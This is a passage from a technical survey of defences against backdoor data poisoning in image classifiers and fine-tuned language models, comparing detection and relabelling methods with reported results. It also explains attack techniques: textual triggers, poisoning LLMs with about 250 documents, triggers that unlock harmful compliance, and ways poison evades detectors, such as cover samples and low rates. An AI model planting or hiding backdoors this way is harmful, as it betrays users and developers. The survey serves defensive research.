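Neither Chan and Ong nor Wang and colleagues tested a clean-label attack. MeCa should be vulnerable to one, since its labeller is meant to recognise aeroplanes and would let poisoned aeroplane images keep their labels. But relabelling lowered the ASR for SIG, a clean-label attack, from 2.64% to 0.22%. Pu and colleagues suggest that a model that has already learned the ordinary task from clean images is hard to backdoor by fine-tuning. Labelling errors may have helped too. The reported percentages all fit a test set of 910 images, which would mean the drop was only from 24 images to two.

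AIBD avoids the problem because its adversarial attack stops only when the model's prediction changes, so a stamped aeroplane that the model classifies as "aeroplane" must get a different label. For the same reason, the hit rate of at least 40% that Yin and colleagues report for all six attacks cannot apply to SIG if they left its labels correct. Their ASR for SIG was 0.33% with adversarial labels and 0.27% with random ones, as one would expect when both are wrong.

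The simplest choice is CSC's virtual class, which is never the target. On CIFAR-10, CSC's ASR was 0.03% for SIG and 0.00% for CL, with clean accuracy about one point or less below that of the undefended models. Unlearning the same suspects instead of relabelling them reduced accuracy under SIG to 49.62%.

### When the suspect is clean

Wang and colleagues' filter rejected about 5,400 of the 49,000 clean images (11%) and about 970 of the 1,000 poisoned ones. Relabelling every rejected image would have added several thousand false labels and removed fewer than a thousand. Wang and colleagues therefore relabel a rejected image only if its neighbours agree more strongly than the neighbours of 80% of the accepted images do, and they warn that the result is sensitive to this threshold.

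Wrongly flagging a clean image does the least harm with MeCa. Its labeller classifies about 84% of unseen images correctly, so most flagged clean images should get their own label back. False flags do much more harm with AIBD, because it always gives a wrong adversarial label to a clean image that the model classifies correctly. In the five attacks for which Yin and colleagues report detection rates, AIBD flagged 1.35% of clean images on average, which would add about 600 false labels in the running example.

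When CSC flags clean images by mistake, it trains the final layer to reject ordinary images. At a 10% poisoning rate, the measured precision implies fewer than 100 clean images among the suspects. These would do little harm if they were scattered, but CSC flags whole clusters, so they are likely to be similar. If aeroplanes photographed against a clear sky formed a small cluster, CSC could label all of them "virtual" and the model would reject new pictures like them. On unpoisoned data, clean accuracy was 1.1 points lower with CSC on GTSRB and 0.7 points lower on CIFAR-100, but slightly higher on the other two datasets, so any such clusters must have been small.

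## Fine-tuned language models

Most of the defences described so far protect image classifiers. With language models, one developer usually pretrains the model on a huge body of general text, and another fine-tunes it on a smaller dataset for a particular task. If the smaller dataset comes from an untrusted source, the defender can, as with images, either attach a part to the model that absorbs the backdoor or edit the data and leave the model unchanged. Attaching a part may be easier here, because a pretrained network has little left to learn except the backdoor, as in TR's tests on vision transformers.

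A common test set is SST-2, which contains sentences from film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative". An attacker might insert the meaningless word "bb" as a trigger into a negative review and label it "positive". The trigger can also be a whole sentence (such as "I watched this 3D movie"), a fixed grammatical structure or the style of the Bible. Structural and stylistic triggers don't add an odd word that a defender could search for.

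### A honeypot on the lower layers

In *Setting the Trap*, Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) first looked for the layers of a language model where a trigger is easiest to detect. They froze the 12-layer RoBERTa-base and trained a small classifier on the output of one layer at a time, using data in which 5% of the samples were poisoned. On the lowest layers (0 to 4), the classifier's loss was very low for poisoned texts and much higher for clean ones. These layers mostly represent words, phrases and syntax, which is enough to recognise a trigger. To judge a review, the classifier needs the meaning of the whole sentence, which appears only in higher layers.

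The defence attaches such a classifier, the honeypot, to the first layer. It consists of one transformer layer and a fully connected layer, and it trains with generalised cross-entropy,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GCE}}=\frac{1-f_y^{\,q}}{q},\qquad q=0.5,$$

where $f_y$ is the probability that the honeypot assigns to the label on file. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $f_y^{\,q}$. A text whose label already has a probability of 0.9 keeps 95% of its usual gradient, while one at 0.1 keeps only 32%. The honeypot therefore concentrates on whatever it finds easy, which is mostly the poison.

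After the honeypot has trained alone for one epoch, the main model starts to learn. Each text's weight in its loss depends on the ratio

$$W(x)=\frac{\ell(f_H(x),y)}{\bar\ell(f_T(x),y)},$$

where $f_H$ is the honeypot, $f_T$ is the main model's classifier, and the bar marks an average over the last 100 training steps. If $W(x)$ is below 0.1, the text gets a weight of zero. When the main model's average loss is 0.5, for example, it ignores every text whose label the honeypot gives a probability above 95%. The defender removes the honeypot after training. This arrangement resembles E2ABL's second head, but the main model simply skips suspected texts and never trains on them under new labels.

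Tang and colleagues argue that the ratio reinforces itself, because the main model's average loss on clean texts falls, which raises their $W(x)$. This seems doubtful because, with batches of 32, the last 100 steps cover only 3,200 texts, so most texts have no recent loss of their own and the average has to be shared between texts. The honeypot's loss alone then determines which texts look most suspicious, and the main model's loss only moves the cut-off.

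On SST-2, the honeypot lowered RoBERTa-base's ASR from 100% to between 7% and 23%, depending on the trigger, and reduced clean accuracy by 0.8 to 2 points. The best earlier defence in the comparison left an ASR of 52% to 61% for every trigger except single words. The honeypot also remained effective when the attacker gave half of the triggered texts their correct labels, much like cover samples (18.31% ASR), and when the attacker combined this with fewer poisoned texts and partial triggers (24.90% ASR).

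The defence is sensitive to the cut-off. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.05 raised the attack success rate for the word trigger from 6.52% to 34.57% but barely changed clean accuracy (93.57% against 93.71%). A defender who checked only clean accuracy would therefore not have noticed that the value was wrong.

ASR also depended on the honeypot's position, staying below 10% with the honeypot on any layer from 0 to 3 and rising from layer 4 onwards. In *DUP*, Hu, Ding and colleagues found that clean and poisoned texts were mixed together at layer 1 of a backdoored BERT model and formed separate clusters at layer 5. This apparent conflict arises because the two methods detect poisoned texts differently. The honeypot is a classifier trained on the poisoned labels, so it can detect a faint trace of the trigger in the lower layers. DUP has no access to the training data and measures how far a text's features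 lie from those of clean texts, so it works only after the backdoored model's later layers have amplified the trace.

### Denoised Product of Experts

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *From Shortcuts to Triggers*, propose a related method, Denoised Product of Experts (DPoE), that needs no cut-off. A shallow "trigger-only" model, made from the first few layers of the same kind of network, trains alongside the main model. If $p$ is the main model's prediction and $b$ the shallow model's, both train on the cross-entropy of the combined prediction

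$$\hat p=\operatorname{softmax}(\log p+\beta\log b),$$

where $\beta$ sets the shallow model's influence. Suppose that the shallow model gives a poisoned review a probability of 0.95 for "positive", the main model is undecided at 0.5, and $\beta=1$. The combined probability is 0.95, so the error left to correct is 0.05. On its own, the main model would have had an error of 0.5, and it now gets a tenth of the usual push towards "positive". On a clean review that leaves the shallow model undecided, the main model gets the full push. The defender deploys only the main model.

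The product weakens the push from false labels without eliminating it, so DPoE adds a technique for learning from noisy labels. Liu and colleagues tried four:

- R-Drop runs each text through the main model twice with different neurons switched off at random and penalises disagreement.
- Label smoothing replaces the certain label with a slightly spread-out one.
- Symmetric cross-entropy adds the reverse cross-entropy that HARVEY uses for sorting.
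- Re-weighting gives less weight to texts on which the shallow model is confident.

No denoising method was best in every case, and symmetric cross-entropy sometimes did worse than no denoising. R-Drop helped most when the attacker mixed word, sentence and syntactic triggers on SST-2, lowering the attack success rate from 28.35% to 12.65%.

The table gives SST-2 results for the honeypot on RoBERTa-base and for DPoE with R-Drop on BERT-base. The last column shows how often a BERT model trained on clean data assigned triggered texts to the target class.

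| Trigger | ASR, honeypot | Clean accuracy, honeypot | ASR, DPoE | Clean accuracy, DPoE | ASR, clean BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 6.56% | 93.71% | 6.14% | 91.16% | 11.18% |
| Sentence | 7.71% | 92.39% | 12.61% | 91.49% | 21.93% |
| Bible style | 20.87% | 93.15% | – | – | – |
| Syntax | 22.90% | 93.34% | 23.03% | 88.85% | 25.22% |
| Mixed | – | – | 12.65% | 89.73% | 20.61% |

Here even a model with no backdoor has an ASR of 25%, whereas an ASR above 20% would be a poor result on CIFAR-10. With only two classes, every error on a negative review counts as a success for the attacker, and rewriting a sentence into an unusual structure makes errors more likely. The backdoor may therefore account for little or none of the remaining ASR for the syntactic trigger.

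DPoE builds its own test set to choose $\beta$ without clean data. It treats a text as poisoned if the shallow model is almost certain of the label and the main model gives that label a probability below 20%, and as clean if the pattern is reversed. The honeypot offers no such test, but DPoE's can fail if the shallow model never learned the trigger. The texts treated as poisoned will then include little actual poison, and the main model can pass with its backdoor intact.

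Both methods date from 2023, and their main tests used BERT and RoBERTa, which are tiny by current standards. DPoE also worked on Llama-2-7B, with an ASR of 7% to 20% on SST-2 and at most 9% on a dataset of offensive tweets. But all these experiments tested classification, and Liu and colleagues left text generation to future work.

### P2P

*P2P*, published in October 2025, describes a method that works through the data and applies to both classification and generation. The defender does not look for poison at all. They take 20% to 30% of the training samples, add a benign trigger in the form of a short prompt, and give each one a label that did not exist before. With $n$ original classes, class $i$ becomes

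$$h(i)=i+n.$$

In one version of the sentiment test, the model can answer "negative", "positive", "bad" or "good". A negative review with the defender's prompt is labelled "bad", and a positive one "good". The defender fine-tunes the model as usual on both the original and edited samples. Afterwards, the defender adds the prompt to every input, accepts only the new labels and translates them back to the original ones.

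The attacker's samples link the trigger to an old label such as "negative". In P2P, the defender's prompt appears in many more samples and moves the model's answers to a different set of labels, where the trigger should have no influence. PDB, which P2P builds on, shifts labels within the existing classes, so a successful attack can look like an ordinary error. P2P avoids this by using separate labels.

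The method's weakness is how it chooses the samples to edit. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 reviews are poisoned with the target "negative", and the defender edits a random 2,500. About 50 of those will be poisoned. They will carry both the attacker's trigger and the defender's prompt, with the label "bad", which is the combination the attacker will use later. NAB avoids this by giving such samples a different class. *P2P* describes the edited samples in one place as a subset of the suspect data and in another as text that a language model wrote or that the defender collected online. It also lists possible security risks from these samples among its limitations. Its proof that ASR tends to zero does not rule out this problem, because it shows only that answers move to the new labels and assumes that the answer will not be "bad".

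The measured results are good nonetheless. The table averages the results for Qwen-3-8B over six attacks (five for the mathematics problems) at poisoning rates of 2% to 5%.

| Task | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, P2P | ASR, no defence | ASR, P2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (2 classes) | 95.00% | 96.38% | 98.92% | 7.18% |
| CR, product reviews (2 classes) | 92.86% | 91.53% | 98.75% | 11.80% |
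| AG's News (4 classes) | 91.83% | 90.78% | 95.91% | 1.20% |
| Ape210K, mathematics | 75.58% | 75.96% | 93.11% | 0.28% |

ASR was again higher on two-class tasks, where ordinary errors raise it most. On SST-2, it stayed below 10% for models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

Generation tasks have no spare classes to move the answers into, so P2P puts a fixed prefix in front of the original response. In a summarisation test, ASR fell from 95.6% to 0.2% on Qwen-3 and from 91.4% to 1.2% on DeepSeek-R1. ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, was unchanged on Qwen-3 and two points lower on DeepSeek-R1. However, the prefix does not correct the response, so if an edited sample contains a malicious response, the model trains on the prefix followed by that response.

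Like NAB, P2P leaves the attacker's backdoor in the model and works only if the defender's trigger is added to every input. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) tries to remove the need for this trigger in models trained to follow instructions. Its first stage also poisons the data defensively, so that the attacker's and defender's triggers share one internal representation. Further training in the second stage then breaks that representation and restores normal behaviour.

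### Relabelling free text

None of these methods supplies a correct answer for a poisoned prompt. In a classification task, the correct label comes from a short list, and even relabelling poisoned samples at random from that list removes much of the backdoor. For free text, someone has to write the correct response.

The methods in earlier sections depend on that short list. E2ABL finds the label that most suspected samples share, forbids it and picks the next most probable class. But *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* defines backdoors in generative models as allowing a different malicious response to each triggered prompt, so there may be no common label to forbid. The next most probable response may also be the same one with a word changed. Random labels would train the model to answer with gibberish, which is a known aim of backdoor attacks. A standard refusal could serve as CSC's virtual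 class, but every clean prompt flagged by mistake would then teach the model to refuse a reasonable request.

Checking a new response can be as hard as writing it. *SafeTune* (2026) considers models fine-tuned on pairs of prompts and hardware designs, where a trigger in the prompt accompanies a Trojan hidden in the circuit. A correct response would be a circuit that performs the function described in the prompt and contains no Trojan. A defender could ask a trusted model to write one, but if that model can do the task well, the untrusted dataset is less useful.

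*Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) comes closest to relabelling free text. Its method, OBBR, uses a language model to rewrite every training sample before fine-tuning, so it doesn't need to detect the poison. For each sample, OBBR retrieves the most similar texts from a collection of benign ones and shows them to the rewriting model as examples of safe phrasing. The test attacks make a model comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. The table gives the average ASR over five such attacks and four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

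| Defence | Stage | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.6% |
| CROW | Changes the fine-tuning | 68.6% |
| CleanGen | Filters the model's output | 49.0% |
| Rewriting without examples | Edits the data | 40.2% |
| OBBR | Edits the data | 30.7% |

Rewriting increased the total time in one test from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes, whereas CleanGen took 34 minutes. It also did not visibly harm ordinary ability. After fine-tuning on a rewritten version of LIMA, a clean instruction dataset, the four models' average scores across seven benchmarks were the same or up to 2.4 points higher.

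But an ASR of 30.7% is still high. On Llama-3.1-8B it was 44.6%, whereas the original model complied with only 2.1% of harmful requests on a separate benchmark. Rewriting also aims to make text harmless, which doesn't ensure that it is true. Halloran and Bhatt mention an earlier attack that makes a model speak negatively about OpenAI whenever the name appears. A polite but unfair paragraph of this kind could keep its bias after a safety rewrite.

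### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

ABL isolates 1% of the data, NAB flags 5% and E2ABL sets aside 20%. These shares suit experiments in which the attacker poisons 10% of the data, but an attacker who targets a large language model needs to poison a far smaller share. Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute showed this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, so the larger models received far more clean data. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount.

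Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples, and raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples made little difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved the same way. The backdoors were simple, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether those planted in pretraining would survive later safety training. In a separate experiment, further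 pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

The result means that a method that isolates a fixed percentage will select a larger share of clean samples as the dataset grows. If an attacker plants 250 samples in a fine-tuning set of 100,000, ABL's 1% is 1,000 samples, so even a perfect ranking would include 750 clean ones, which the model would also unlearn. In a set of one million, 9,750 of the 10,000 isolated samples would be clean. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 1% of the pretraining data is 2.6 billion tokens, of which the poison makes up about one in 6,200. Isolating a fixed number of samples would suit this threat better, but the defender doesn't know how many samples are poisoned, and the ranking would have to place a few hundred of them at the very top of millions.

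How much this matters depends on what the defender does with the suspected samples. Removing 1% of a large dataset does little harm, even if nearly all the removed samples are clean, provided that they include most of the poison. Unlearning or relabelling the same samples damages thousands of good examples. P2P avoids this problem because it doesn't select suspected samples, but it has to edit at least a fifth of the data, however little of it is poisoned.

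Scores based on changes during training can also be hard to use in pretraining, because developers often train on most documents only once. E2ABL, for example, compares a sample's loss from one epoch to the next.

### Filtering without a fixed percentage

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, score each fine-tuning sample separately and let the distribution of scores determine how many to drop. For each sample, GradSentry computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's output layer. This gradient is a matrix, and its singular values $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_k$ measure how strongly it acts in each of $k=16$ independent directions. The score is their normalised entropy,

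$$\bar H=-\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}p_j\log p_j,\qquad p_j=\frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_l\sigma_l},$$

which is near 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all are equally strong. Zhao and colleagues expect poisoned samples to score higher, because they have to teach the ordinary task and the link from trigger to response at once. GradSentry places its threshold in the valley between the two peaks of the score distribution, or at 0.7 if there is no clear valley.

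GradSentry found every poisoned sample in four question-answering datasets, with four attacks on each and a poisoning rate of 10%. After filtering, Llama-2-7B's attack success rate was 0%. GradSentry also found every poisoned sample at all rates from 1% to 90%. False alarms varied more, and on one dataset, WebQA, over 40% of the samples it dropped were clean, though this did little harm to accuracy. Scoring took 20 to 50 milliseconds per sample.

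The lowest poisoning rate in these tests, 1%, is still four times the rate of 250 samples in 100,000 (0.25%). The attacks may also have been unusually easy to spot, because they all lengthen the correct answer with the same invitation to click on a malicious link. The output layer's gradient is a sum with one term for each token, so it can spread over only a few directions for a very short answer and over more for a longer one. If the loss covers only the answer, adding a dozen tokens to an answer of two or three words would raise the entropy even if the addition was harmless. A poisoned response as long as the clean one it replaced would be a harder test.

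## Detection from feature statistics, and attacks that hide from it

GradSentry uses gradients, whereas an older group of detectors for images uses features, the numbers that a network's later layers compute for each image. The defender trains an ordinary network on the suspect data, backdoor included, and looks for images whose features don't fit their class. The defender then removes those images and trains a new network on the rest, with the same architecture and training procedure.

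### Outliers within a class

Activation clustering, from 2018, is the simplest of these detectors. According to *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), it divides each class's final-layer features into two clusters and flags the smaller one. In the running example, one cluster should hold the real aeroplanes and the other the stamped images labelled "aeroplane". But each group has 5,000 images, so size alone doesn't show which cluster is poisoned.

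Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, score each image separately. They subtract the class's average features $\bar R$ from each image's features $R(x_i)$ and find the direction $v$ along which the differences are largest overall (the top singular vector). The score is

$$\tau_i=\big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2 .$$

Suppose ten images carry the label "aeroplane" and have two features each. The first feature is −1 for eight real aeroplanes and 4 for two stamped frogs. The second is 1 for half of each group and −1 for the other half. Both features average zero. The squared values sum to 40 for the first feature and 10 for the second, so $v$ points along the first. Each aeroplane scores 1 and each frog scores 16.

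If the groups are closer together, with a first feature of −0.25 for the aeroplanes and 1 for the frogs, the squares of the first feature sum to only 2.5, so $v$ points along the second feature instead. All ten images then score 1, and the frogs no longer stand out.

Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if the two groups' averages are far enough apart:

$$\|\mu_{\text{clean}}-\mu_{\text{poison}}\|^2\ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

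where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the class and $\sigma^2$ limits how much either group varies in any direction. The distance must be about $7.7\sigma$ when 10% of the class is poisoned and $24.5\sigma$ when the share is 1%. Even then, the guarantee allows a fraction of the poison, up to $\varepsilon$, to score below the threshold.

To test the method, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled images, each with a small mark, to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 images. Removal usually left at most ten of them. After retraining, the attack success rate was within 1.5 percentage points of a clean model's. The same calculation failed on raw pixels because the mark shows up in the statistics only after a network has amplified it.

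The defender must also guess an upper limit for $\varepsilon$. The method removes $1.5\varepsilon$ of every class, so a guess of 10% discards 15% of each class, including classes without any poison.

SPECTRE, from 2021, addresses the failure in the second example. It estimates each class's average and spread in a way that a minority of outliers can't distort much, then whitens the features, which means rescaling them so that clean images vary equally in all directions. The aeroplanes in the example don't differ in the first feature, so stretching that axis separates the frogs from them again. SPECTRE then removes the images that deviate furthest in the most unusual directions.

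### How poison blends in

All three detectors assume that poisoned and clean samples of a class separate in feature space. ABL and its successors assume that the network learns poisoned samples before clean ones. Attackers can use the same methods to weaken both assumptions.

Cover samples carry the trigger but keep their correct labels, which makes the trigger a less reliable clue. If the attacker in the running example added 5,000 stamped pictures with their true labels, only half of the stamped pictures would be labelled "aeroplane". The network would have to combine the patch with other details to fit both groups. This takes longer to learn, and it leaves the features of poisoned images closer to those of clean ones.

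A low poisoning rate $\varepsilon$ also helps the attacker. If the means of the clean and poisoned samples in a class are a distance $d$ apart, this gap adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)d^2$ to the variance of the class, so cutting $\varepsilon$ from 10% to 1% shrinks this term by a factor of about nine. Fewer poisoned samples also push the network less strongly towards the backdoor in each epoch.

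In a clean-label attack, the ordinary features of the poisoned images match those of their neighbours. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tests spectral signatures against one such attack, with 100 poisoned images in the target class. The detector was given the target class and flagged 135 images, but for most pairs of classes it found none of the poisoned images, and at best it found almost half of them.

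### Tests of the learned-first assumption

Guo and colleagues tested how well defences based on early learning detect poisoned samples in CIFAR-10. They used three attacks, each at poisoning rates of 5% and 0.3%: a patch attack, AdapBlend (which adds cover samples) and Freq (a clean-label attack). The table gives the share of poisoned samples flagged, then the share of clean samples flagged. The last three rows show their own method, Prototype-Guided Robust Learning (PGRL), and its two parts.

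| Defence | Patch, 5% | Patch, 0.3% | AdapBlend, 5% | AdapBlend, 0.3% | Freq, 5% | Freq, 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | 95 / 1 | 2 / 5 | 0 / 5 | 0 / 5 | 93 / 1 | 1 / 5 |
| PIPD | 95 / 0 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 91 / 0 | 0 / 2 |
| ASD | 100 / 47 | 12 / 50 | 39 / 51 | 33 / 50 | 91 / 49 | 62 / 49 |
| V&B | 100 / 19 | 65 / 36 | 5 / 25 | 8 / 45 | 100 / 41 | 100 / 48 |
| Label check alone | 1 / 1 | 5 / 2 | 98 / 2 | 95 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
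| Distance weights alone | 98 / 2 | 99 / 1 | 99 / 2 | 7 / 1 | 91 / 2 | 97 / 2 |
| PGRL | 99 / 2 | 100 / 3 | 96 / 3 | 86 / 2 | 93 / 3 | 93 / 3 |

ABL found 95% of the patched samples at the higher poisoning rate. At the lower rate, it flagged about three of the 150 poisoned images and some 2,500 clean ones, which is worse than choosing at random. With cover samples, it found no poisoned images at either rate. The PIPD paper reported success against AdapBlend, but Guo and colleagues found that PIPD succeeds only when the dataset contains no cover samples.

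The failure may not extend to every defence that depends on early learning. TR withstood WaNet and Dynamic with cover samples in its own experiments, and Guo and colleagues tested neither TR nor HARVEY. But the results for ABL are clear, and they affect any method that uses ABL's loss to select suspect samples, as NAB does in its main experiments.

### Prototype-Guided Robust Learning

PGRL needs ten clean images per class, or 100 for CIFAR-10. The network first trains on these alone for five epochs. PGRL then averages their features within each class to get a prototype, and gives every training image the label of the nearest prototype, with an adjustment that prevents it from assigning the whole batch to one class. If this label differs from the image's label in the dataset, the network does not train on the image.

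The label check works against AdapBlend because the cover samples that hide the poison from ABL also make the network learn the backdoor later. The network therefore learns to classify a stamped frog as a frog before it learns the backdoor. Without cover samples, the network learns the patch early and predicts the false label, so the check misses the poison. Like other label checks, this one also misses clean-label poison.

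PGRL's other part covers these cases. It compares each image's features with those of the clean images in its labelled class and assigns the image a weight between −1 and 1. The network unlearns each image with a negative weight until it no longer predicts that image's label. The weights depend on poisoned and clean images being separated in feature space, so they fail against AdapBlend at 0.3%, where the label check succeeds.

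With both parts, ASR was below 2% and clean accuracy above 91% in all six tests. On a 540,000-image version of ImageNet, PGRL reduced ASR from 97% to 1% and clean accuracy from 67% to 66%.

PGRL failed against an attacker who knew its details. Guo and colleagues argue that the trigger in this test worked more like an adversarial example, a pattern that fools many models whether or not they contain a backdoor. That may be true, but the deployed model still gives the attacker's answer when the trigger is present.

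### Residuals against clean references

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, deal with the ordinary variation that hides poison. An aeroplane on a runway and one in the sky have different features, and this difference can be larger than the one a trigger makes. SCR therefore builds a separate clean baseline for each image. It takes the features $h^r_j$ of clean reference images with the same label and finds the mixture closest to the inspected image's features $h_i$. What remains is the residual

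$$r_i=h_i-\sum_j\alpha_{ij}h^r_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_j\alpha_{ij}=1 .$$

An unusual but clean aeroplane can also leave a large residual, so SCR looks for residuals that many images in a class share. It selects a class only if its shared shift is far stronger than those of the other classes. Within that class, it flags the images whose residuals extend furthest in the shared direction, using a threshold set from the clean references.

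The table gives averages over twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on each of the other datasets, mostly at poisoning rates of 1% or 5%. SCR uses 30 references per class. The last column gives ASR after removing the flagged images and retraining.

| Dataset | Clean references | Poison found, SCR | Clean images flagged, SCR | Poison found, best of eight rivals | ASR, SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
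| CIFAR-10 | 300 | 99.71% | 1.96% | 85.95% (SPECTRE) | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,000 | 99.87% | 0.43% | 68.82% (SAM-Beatrix) | 0.08% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 6,000 | 99.81% | 0.23% | 87.00% (Confusion Training) | 0.12% |

SCR found at least 98% of the poisoned samples in every test, including those with cover samples. Yang and colleagues gave SPECTRE the target class and the number of poisoned samples, but it found only 54% of them for WaNet and 38% for the clean-label attack COMBAT on CIFAR-10.

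SCR removes images only from the classes it selects, so even a false positive rate of 1.96% can remove a large share of one class. On CIFAR-10, that rate amounts to nearly 1,000 clean images. If they all come from the target class, that class loses about a fifth of its images, and under TaCT, where the rate was 5.94%, it loses more than half. After retraining, accuracy on the target class averaged 92.95%, compared with 95.26% when Yang and colleagues removed exactly the poisoned samples. Most of this loss is not visible in overall accuracy (94.61% against 94.87%).

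Selecting classes is still essential. Without this step, SCR flagged between 47% and 63% of the clean images. On unpoisoned datasets, SCR selected no class and so removed nothing. But comparing classes assumes a single target class. In an all-to-all attack, every class would contain poison, so none might stand out. SCR also performs worse with only a few references per class, because they don't cover the ordinary variation within the class.

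### Learning from poison already found

A person who checks images for a clean reference set may also find poisoned ones, and most defences make no use of them. SAGE uses both kinds. Its default set for CIFAR-10 has 22 images: two clean ones from each class and two poisoned ones. Han and colleagues train a feature extractor on a different dataset, CIFAR-100, so that images of the same class lie close together. Each image in the suspect dataset then gets the score

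$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is its similarity to verified image $j$, and $g_j$ is 1 if that image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. SAGE removes images that score at least 0.5. Suppose $\tau=13$ and an image has a similarity of 0.8 to both poisoned examples and 0.5 to all 20 clean ones. The poisoned examples then count about 49 times as much each, and the score is 0.83. (The paper reports learned values of both 13.0 and 3.5 for what appears to be the same extractor. With 3.5, the score would be only 0.22.)

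SAGE's best results are for attacks without a trigger, in which the poison makes the model misclassify one particular test image. It found at least 480 of 500 poisoned samples on CIFAR-10 and removed between 0.5% and 1% of the clean ones. On Tiny ImageNet, it found only 126 of 250.

SAGE does much worse against backdoors. Han and colleagues tested four clean-label attacks that poisoned 500 CIFAR-10 images, and report attack success rate (ASR) and accuracy but no detection rates. SAGE reduced ASR from about 90% to 13.1% for Narcissus, 27.2% for Wicked-BadNets, 34.0% for Wicked-SIG and 46.2% for Wicked-Blended. Activation clustering reduced ASR to 4.3% for Narcissus but had almost no effect on the three Wicked attacks. FLARE reduced ASR to about 10% or less for all four attacks, but removed so much data that clean accuracy fell to between 46% and 55%.

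SAGE works only if the verified poisoned images resemble the other poisoned images. An attacker could make the poisoned images more varied, though this might weaken the attack. Han and colleagues did not test this. Finding the two verified examples may also take a lot of work. At a 1% poisoning rate, an inspector choosing images at random and making no mistakes would have to check about 200 to find two.

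### How clean the reference set must be

Han and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poison that altered images but not labels. In the same study, the performance of five defences collapsed when less than 1% of their supposedly clean set was poisoned. One of them did worse than random selection with a single poisoned image among 100.

A defender can't rely on an unchecked random sample of the suspect data to be clean. If 1% of the data is poisoned, a random sample of 100 images has only a 37% chance of containing no poison. At 10%, the chance is practically zero. The references have to come from a trusted source or careful inspection, and the effort of obtaining them grows with the number of classes.

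The size of the clean set matters too. Confusion Training adds mislabelled clean images so that the network can fit little besides the poison. In Guo and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, it found nearly all the poison with 2,000 clean images. With 100, it wrongly flagged 23% to 69% of the clean training data, and accuracy fell below 88%. PGRL did well with the same 100 images, so a small set can be enough for a method that relies on it less.

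### Unbalanced data and a certificate

Most experiments use classes of equal size. *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reduced nine of the ten classes in several datasets and had the attacker relabel images from the small classes as the large one. At an imbalance ratio of 100, for example, the large class has 5,000 images and the small classes have 50. The same number of poisoned samples produced a higher ASR than with balanced classes, because the network already favours the large class. Detectors that rely on class statistics also got worse, because 50 images are too few to estimate those statistics well.

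RPP tests each image by itself. It adds random noise to the image three times, records the largest change in any class probability each time, and averages the three changes to get a score. Like MeCa, RPP relies on the assumption that predictions on poisoned images stay stable, so it flags images with low scores. The threshold is set so that about 5% of a set of 100 clean images score below it.

The table gives averages over ten attacks on CIFAR-10, calculated from the individual scores. Each cell shows the share of poisoned images found and the share of clean images flagged.

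| Detector | Imbalance ratio 2 | Imbalance ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 42.6% / 6.5% | 24.0% / 7.6% |
| Activation clustering | 37.0% / 18.4% | 14.8% / 2.3% |
| ABL | 20.7% / 3.3% | 1.0% / 1.2% |
| RPP | 91.2% / 10.8% | 71.3% / 13.2% |

RPP is the best of these four, but it misses more than a quarter of the poisoned samples at the higher ratio. An attacker who knows the method can lower the detection rate further. With a weaker trigger and more poisoned samples, the rate fell to 46.5% at a ratio of 200. It was 59.7% when some triggered images kept their correct labels, much like cover samples.

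Lin and colleagues call RPP a certified detector because they prove that it catches a poisoned sample if the trigger is large enough:

$$\|\delta\|_2\ge\sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(p-\zeta)-\Phi^{-1}(\bar p_t)\big).$$

Here $\|\delta\|_2$ is the size of the change to the pixels, $\sigma$ is the noise level and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The model gives the triggered image a probability $p$ of belonging to the target class, $\zeta$ is an upper limit on that image's score, and $\bar p_t$ is an upper limit on how often the model assigns the noisy image without a trigger to the target class. With $\sigma=1$, $p-\zeta=0.5$ and $\bar p_t=0.05$, the trigger must have size at least 1.64, slightly less than the size of a change that turns one RGB pixel from black to white on a scale of 0 to 1.

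The certificate describes which attacks RPP should catch, but a defender can't calculate it for an unknown trigger. It also assumes that noise always lowers the probability of the target class, and it doesn't cover attacks with more than one trigger or target.

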